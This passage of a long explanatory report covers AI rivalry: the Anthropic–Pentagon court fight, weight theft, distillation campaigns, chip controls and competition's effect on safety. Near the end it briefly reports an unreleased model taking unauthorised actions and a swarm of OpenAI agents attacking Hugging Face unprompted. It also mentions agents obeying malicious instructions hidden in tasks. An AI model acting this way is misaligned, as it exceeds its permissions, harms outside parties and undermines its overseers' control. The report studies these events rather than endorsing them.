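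The judges in Washington gave the Pentagon more deference and were interpreting a different law, the 2018 Act. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The 2018 Act also covers attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority held that this did not require bad intentions. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the judges as looking at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, fears that the government could now treat ordinary licence terms as a security risk. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had the same objection. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront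 enforcement of restrictions".

Both cases may continue. Lin's ruling was still in force when the DC Circuit ruled, though observers expected the government to appeal. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the DC Circuit to rehear the Washington case. They had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would probably agree to rehear the case, because the full court had overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but it can't stop its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

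### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's main argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a department's budget, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) makes a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that an armed force cannot plan around an important tool if its supplier keeps control over some lawful uses. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. News reports had linked Claude to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.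 Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to how the military had used its tools in the operation Michael described.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It said current models were too unreliable for weapons that fire without human approval, a technical judgement that could change as models improve. The inconsistent answers that Jensen and colleagues got from models in simulated crises support that judgement, at least for language models. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. There is good evidence for this too, since AI agents can unmask some anonymous writers cheaply and make more use of the location data that agencies buy without a warrant. But whether the law should change is a political question, and the Pentagon's objection to a company deciding is strongest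 here. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in its reputation for caution, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States shortly after the designation.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that backed Anthropic in court, argued that people's privacy should not depend on the decisions of a few powerful people in companies or government. It wants Congress to pass privacy laws, which would address the weakness in both positions. "All lawful uses" protects Americans only as well as the law does, and the government often interprets that law in secret. A contract covers only one supplier, and the two sides can change it without telling anyone, whereas a statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used.

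### Google's pledge and China's laws

Google has refused the Pentagon before. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a protest against its work on Project Maven, the targeting programme, and the company let the contract lapse. It then promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it removed both promises. In a blog post, executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it. Google thus used the rivalry between states to explain why it had dropped the limits, though it also had business reasons, as competitors were winning military contracts.

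Chinese companies have less room to refuse. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and assist state intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when police or security agencies need data. Legal scholars disagree about how far the vaguely worded 2017 law reaches. Companies do sometimes resist officials. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent had declined to hand over customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank, although regulators later tightened their control of such data. That dispute was about a valuable asset, and a company would find it much harder to refuse a request from the Ministry of State Security.

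American law can compel companies too. Yahoo challenged a secret surveillance order in 2008 and lost. The larger difference is that an American company can fight its government openly and stay in business. Anthropic sued the defence secretary, won in one court and went on selling to the public. No Chinese company is known to have openly fought its government's security agencies, and one that tried could not expect independent judges to protect it.

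### Does one refusal make a difference?

Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of AI for long. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that by September 10 about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other companies' models, including all the work on Maven. Her source is Michael, who had a stake in the dispute. He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. Another official told her that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, but blamed the government's limited tools rather than the models that had replaced Claude.

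Earlier refusals ended in much the same way. Maven continued without Google. In 2016 Apple refused to write software to unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, and the FBI dropped its court case after paying another company to get in.

If a government has four possible suppliers and each independently has an even chance of refusing, all four will refuse only one time in 16. In practice the decisions are not independent, and a government can push the other suppliers towards agreeing by punishing the first to refuse. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. Other companies will have noticed, even though the order to contractors did not stay in force.

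A refusal has more effect when the supplier is hard to replace. The Pentagon needed months to stop using Claude because it had relied on that one model for classified work, and Michael has since called that dependence a mistake. In April, while one form of the designation was in force, the National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. No other company had then shown a model as good at hacking. This lead gave Anthropic bargaining power that its contract had not, but such leads last only months.

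The dispute may also have affected the terms other companies got. If OpenAI has described its agreement accurately, the Pentagon accepted limits much like those it had rejected from Anthropic. That would mean the dispute was partly about who enforces the limits, or about Anthropic's public criticism. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a petition asking their companies to take Anthropic's position. If every leading American company took that position, the Pentagon would have to bargain, compel them or settle for a weaker model.

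If companies refuse, a government could still use an open-weight model, which has no supplier to object. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in its contract, because the company could neither see what the military asked Claude to do nor stop it. One company can delay a government by some months and make it argue its case in public, but it can't prevent the use as long as competitors will supply the same thing.

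## How do rivals steal, copy and withhold each other's AI?

Governments and companies that cannot buy a rival's AI can try to steal it or train an imitation on its answers. They can also withhold something the rival needs, such as chips.

Theft can make a race more dangerous by shrinking the leader's advantage. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with enmity at 0.5, a theft that cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 percent. A leader that expects theft might also see less point in hurrying, since its rival will soon have whatever it builds. But the leader would then have to accept losing its lead, which American policy aims to prevent.

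### What is worth taking?

The most complete way to steal a model is to copy its weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copied the weights would avoid that cost and could run the model without its maker's restrictions or monitoring. The thief would still need chips, and would have to know or work out the model's basic design.

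Weights are also large, which helps defenders. At one gigabit per second, a thief would need about four and a half hours to copy a two-terabyte model. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, the same theft would take 23 days, giving the company more time to notice. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits very useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

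Training methods are harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, write that a few lines of code or a short conversation can be enough to reveal one. They mainly recommend dividing up knowledge so that few people know a whole method. To protect its methods from the most capable states, a company might also have to restrict remote work, travel and communication, which would slow its research.

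Rivals also want chip designs, the knowledge in employees' heads, and governments' plans. For instance, a Chinese company that learned early of a new American export rule could stockpile chips before the rule took effect.

### Five levels of security

RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It then defined five levels of security by the attacker that each should stop:

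| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-step logins and standard commercial security products |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
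| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

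On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below level 3. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* notes that the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) adds that security reviews found potential exposure to catastrophic misuse. If the report is right, the two companies with the highest-ranked models are not ready for a routine operation by a leading intelligence service, let alone a high-priority one.

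No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. RAND counts one or two leaks of leading models, Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024. Both apparently came from outsiders the companies had trusted with copies. The lack of a known state theft is only mildly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

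### Insiders and impostors

The clearest proven theft was by an employee. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages about the chips, networks and software Google uses to train large models, while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. According to the indictment, he pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop, converted it to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The verdict does not establish that Beijing ordered the theft, because economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government, not that the government ordered it.

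Companies also accuse each other. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken its secrets before a planned move to OpenAI. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The company's executives believed that the hacker was a private individual, not someone working for a state.

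In October 2026 the security firm Proofpoint described a group it links to China, TA419, that was trying to steal the emails of AI policy experts. The hackers posed as former US officials and an Anthropic employee (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*). Their emails proposed working together on AI, then led the experts to websites that stole passwords. Mascellino (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*, reports that the hackers wanted access to the experts' Microsoft 365 accounts. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026), the group approached fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations.

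The small number of targets suggests that the hackers wanted what particular people knew. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reported that Proofpoint had found a similarly narrow campaign in May 2024, when Chinese-speaking hackers emailed malicious software to fewer than ten people connected with one leading American AI organisation. Proofpoint sells protection against such emails, so it has a commercial interest in publicising them.

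The United States spies on technology companies too. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe how the National Security Agency broke into the servers of Huawei, now China's leading designer of AI chips, and obtained the source code of some products. American officials say they do not pass such secrets to American companies, but outsiders cannot check this.

### How distillation works

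A laboratory can imitate a model without stealing its weights. Distillation trains one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger one, the "teacher":

1. The laboratory collects many tasks in the skill it wants, such as repairing computer code.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. Software discards answers that fail a check, for example code that does not run.
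4. The student predicts each saved answer one token at a time. If it gives the teacher's next token a probability of only 10 percent, training adjusts its weights to raise that figure.
5. In some cases the teacher also marks the student's own answers, and further training rewards the student for good marks.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model shows how well this can work. The company trained a much smaller model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The smaller model then solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a hard mathematics competition. It solved 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

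DeepSeek owned the teacher model in that case. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude as a teacher through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, including a far larger one that it attributed to Alibaba.

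| Company | When | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

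Anthropic identified the laboratories from internet addresses, payment methods and details in the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The September report also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing customers' requests to Claude without their knowledge and saving the exchanges for training. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably connected with the Chinese military, had uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras to analyse one person's movements. If Anthropic is right, a Chinese company's attempt to copy Claude let Anthropic see Chinese military surveillance.

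These accusations rest on Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot inspect, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns against their models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately answer reporters' requests for comment on the February accusations. Earlier, when Nature published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it used contained some text that OpenAI's models had written.

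### Is it theft?

Fortune (2026) frames the dispute as where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Distillation itself is standard. Anthropic uses it to make smaller versions of its own models, and in 2023 Stanford researchers openly trained a model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model.

The strongest case is for breach of contract. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and its terms forbid customers to use Claude's answers to build competing models. Fraud is also possible, since Anthropic says the networks supplying access often used false identities and stolen payment cards and login keys. But middlemen run many of these networks, and a laboratory that bought access from one might not have known how the middleman got its accounts.

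"Theft" is harder to establish in law. American copyright generally protects only work with a human author, so a model's answers have little protection. A trade-secret claim might be stronger where a laboratory extracted reasoning that Anthropic deliberately hides. Critics also accuse Anthropic of a double standard, because it trained its models on other people's writing. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

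### How much of China's progress does copying explain?

Anthropic says Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, similarly argues that engineering alone does not explain China's apparent efficiency gains.

If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens of Claude's writing, the total would be 151 billion tokens. That is about 0.4 percent of the roughly 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train its Qwen3 models, released in 2025. If the exchanges were ten times as long, the share would be about 4 percent. Distillation on this scale cannot have supplied most of a Chinese model's knowledge.

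However, DeepSeek's experiment with 800,000 examples shows that a small amount of a teacher model's writing can greatly improve a student model's reasoning. The campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax were all larger than that and targeted programming and the skills of AI agents, two areas in which Chinese models have improved quickly. DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, with 150,000 exchanges before February, so it is unlikely to explain much of the company's success unless Anthropic missed most of the activity.

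Copying also does little to help a student model surpass its teacher. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 at front-end coding in July 2026, which suggests that Moonshot had done important work of its own. Distillation probably explains part of why China is only about three months behind, but much less of how it became competitive in the first place. Anthropic's claim will look stronger if its new defences succeed and Chinese models then fall further behind in programming.

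### Chip controls and their reversals

The United States also tries to deny China the hardware for training and running models. The policy has changed direction several times:

| Date | American decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Adds the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply | Tighter |
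| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, a still weaker Nvidia chip | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Agrees to allow H20 sales, later in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Announces that Nvidia may sell China the much stronger H200, with a 25 percent share for the government | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries | Tighter |

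Six days before the December decision, Anthropic's head of national security urged senators to resist it. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor under American control that could let China catch up. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued against bans, saying they give Chinese chipmakers their home market. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and Nvidia wants to supply them.

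The November rule addresses a gap in the earlier ones, under which a Chinese company could rent chips in a foreign data centre without bringing any into China. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that certain exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences. The summit on November 19, three days after the rule, produced no agreement on technology.

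Smuggling is another way around the controls. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. President Trump said the same day that China could buy the H200 legally.

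### Do the controls slow China or make it self-reliant?

Chinese developers themselves have described a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem. In a December 2025 paper, DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. These statements are better evidence than American officials' claims, since a company gains little by admitting a weakness, although Liang had a reason to complain about the ban.

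Chhabra told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. He advocates the controls, and his figures are a year old.

There is also good evidence that China is replacing American chips. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed its sale, and Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Meituan's June 2026 model, trained entirely on Chinese chips, shows that the replacements are adequate for training. But China made self-reliance in chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the main controls. The controls probably had more effect on private companies, which had preferred Nvidia's products and now had a reason to help Huawei improve its own.

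Of the two main types of control, a ban on selling chips encourages self-reliance by giving Chinese chipmakers more customers, while a ban on selling manufacturing equipment hinders it by limiting how many good chips they can make. Only the Dutch company ASML produces the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and China cannot legally buy those machines.

The evidence suggests that the controls have slowed China and sped up its search for alternatives. China's small lag does not prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how small it would be without them. The benefit to the United States is likely to shrink as Chinese chips improve, so the controls delay China more reliably than they secure a permanent US lead.

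### What China withholds, and what America now depends on

China can also withhold rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. It had 91 percent of the world's capacity to refine them in 2024, according to figures EconoTimes cites. Beijing has suspended some of its export controls on rare earths until January 10, 2027, but still restricts seven others.

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), carried by AsiaOne, reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. It exempts technology already made public in papers or open-source releases. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's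 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

The draft matters to American companies because many now build on Chinese open-weight models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as examples. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), published by The Record, reports their explanation that the models are cheap, easy to adapt and good. The chairmen called the companies' use of these models a security risk that would take years to undo. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models.

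Some evidence supports the security concern. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents using American frontier models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The result is evidence of weak protection against third parties, not of deliberate sabotage by the developer. Newer models may do better.

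A ban would leave companies with less advanced models. On Raschka's index from early December, the best American open-weight model was 84 days further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one, so a company that switched would lose almost three months of progress. The dependence is also weaker than China's dependence on foreign chips, because a company that has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, though Beijing could stop Moonshot from releasing its successor.

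## Does competition lead AI companies to cut back on safety?

An AI company with a narrow lead has a reason to hurry, because an extra month of testing could let a rival launch first. People who say competition harms safety mean that a company spends less on safety, or releases its models sooner, than it would without rivals.

This is hard to prove because nobody can observe the same company without its rivals. Companies also keep most of their testing and spending secret. A monopoly would want revenue early too, so haste alone is not evidence that competition is to blame. The best evidence would be a company that changed course soon after a rival's launch, or an internal document in which managers gave the rival as their reason. Most of the available evidence has other possible explanations:

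| Evidence | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| A company tests for less time | Automated tests are faster |
| It weakens a written safety policy | The old policy was unworkable |
| Former employees complain of haste | They left after losing an argument |
| Outside graders give it low marks | It does more than it publishes |

### How companies react to a rival's launch

Google's response to ChatGPT is the closest case to a natural experiment on this question. By 2021 Google had built a capable chatbot but kept it from the public, partly because it might give false or offensive answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two months later, The New York Times reported that a Google presentation included a proposal to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept when releasing AI. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. Bloomberg then reported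 that a manager had overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority.

The public's response to ChatGPT also showed Google that people would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes. That might have persuaded even a monopoly to release one, but a monopoly would have had less reason to do it within four months.

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. The company said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less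 than a week to check o3, a more capable model. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

Automation can shorten many tests, but it helps less with dangers nobody has thought to test for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

There is less evidence about spending. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that much. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His account is evidence that OpenAI put products ahead of safety, but not that competition caused it to do so.

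### What the companies' policies allow

Some companies' safety policies take competitors' actions into account. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

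OpenAI reasons that withholding a dangerous ability achieves little if it is already available elsewhere. This may be right in a particular case, but if every company adopts the same rule, the least careful developer can gradually lower the standard for all of them.

Anthropic had a similar exception in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in February 2026 it changed the policy more fundamentally. The original 2023 version committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and any delay now depends partly on whether Anthropic is leading the race. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy is stricter in some respects, as it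 also requires regular published reports on risk.

Kaplan's explanation is unusually direct evidence, because a company known for caution named its competitors as a reason for giving up a promise. But it concerns what Anthropic might do in future and doesn't show that the company skipped a test.

### What outside graders and experts think

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that called in 2023 for a pause in AI development, asks independent experts to grade AI companies on safety. In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies got a D or D−. The grades rely heavily on what companies publish. Rivals in the same market got different grades, which suggests that competition does not dictate how careful a company is. But none of the eight scored above a D for its plans to control AI far more capable than people, and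 this is the safety work that customers have the least immediate reason to pay for.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 sources of risk, including competition. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause each of five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

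The experts gave competition an average severity rating of 3.49 if organisations and governments carried on as they were, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest on the list. They put its chance of causing catastrophic harm at 16.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6 percent). With practical safety measures, the chance fell to between 5 and 10 percent. Five other risks, including dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, stayed above 10 percent even with those measures, so the experts seem to have thought competition easier to manage.

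The study is weaker evidence about whether competition causes companies to cut back on safety. The experts were given a definition that described a race among developers or states as "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". Because the definition already included the effect, the experts were estimating how much harm would follow from it. The definition also grouped companies with states. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not as measured frequencies.

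### Lobbying that cites China

Competition can also weaken safety if companies persuade governments that regulating AI would let China take the lead. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested to the Senate that an agency should license the most capable models. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws, citing competition with China. Leading the Future, a political fund started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and technology executives, has used a similar argument against state regulation.

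Citing China does not prove that China is the motive. But if these arguments succeed, they remove a legal minimum that would have limited how far companies could cut back on safety to compete.

The industry is also divided. Anthropic cites China when it argues for export controls, but it has supported state laws that require companies to disclose their safety procedures. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, called for mandatory outside testing of the most capable models and for government power to block a dangerous release, comparing this to how American regulators treat aircraft. A company that fears losing ground by being careful alone has good reason to want rules that also bind its competitors. A large company also has good reason to want mandatory testing if its smaller competitors can't afford it.

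### Does safety pay?

Competition can also reward caution. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described a "Race to the Top". When recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why. He wrote that those companies then almost always became more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes had a similar effect. This is one chief executive's account of his own company's success. Claude's rise to the top of the app charts after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is consistent with his account, though those users were rewarding a public stand rather than a better safety test.

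Lawsuits can make it expensive for AI companies to rush a release. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged that it had cut months of planned testing of GPT-4o to a week to launch before Google. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month but denied responsibility. The threat of such lawsuits gives companies a reason to test for harms that victims can trace to their products, but less reason to guard against a disaster so large that they could never pay the damages.

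Companies have also held models back. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. That delay began before ChatGPT showed how large the market could be, but Anthropic also decided to withhold Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, at the height of the competition. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks. One of its models had taken unauthorised actions in an incident reported in July. OpenAI had already disclosed a similar pause.

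Companies still take some costly precautions despite competition. There is fairly good evidence that competition has led them to release models sooner and make weaker safety promises, especially for Google in 2023 and Anthropic's policy in 2026. There is much less evidence that it has reduced total spending on safety, which may well have grown along with the companies. Companies seem most willing to stop after a visible incident, when continuing would also hurt their business.

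### The attempt to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. In their statement, they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). More than 1,300 people eventually signed. The signatories included Amodei, several chief scientists and company co-founders (The AI Daily Brief, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026). Critics replied that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

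The signatories know the pressure firsthand, so their statement is good evidence that it exists. The pressure is also a convenient explanation for executives who would rather not slow down.

On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons to slow down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without instructions to do so. Pacing would not stop training, he wrote, but would give companies time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. His plan had three steps:

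1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) adds that OpenAI also agreed to admit evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

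Others objected to the push for slower AI development. Nvidia's Jensen Huang advised developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026) reports that President Trump called the push a conspiracy that benefits China.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This supports the claim that a company loses commercial advantage if it slows down alone. It also explains the critics' suspicion,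 since an agreement that preserves companies' relative positions benefits whichever company is ahead.

### What a six-week delay achieves

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed training its next model. It moved pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

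Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

The delay fits Anthropic's revised policy, since the company had the highest-ranked public model at the time. Because the delay is expensive, it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. But outsiders cannot tell whether the company would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

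In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals have not stopped training. If the estimate is right, Anthropic bears most of the burden of its delay while the world gains a few days. The estimate covers only timing, so it leaves out whatever the reassigned staff achieve and any influence on other companies.

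### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web reported that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

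Such limits need a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a perplexity that no company could go below without showing its safeguards.

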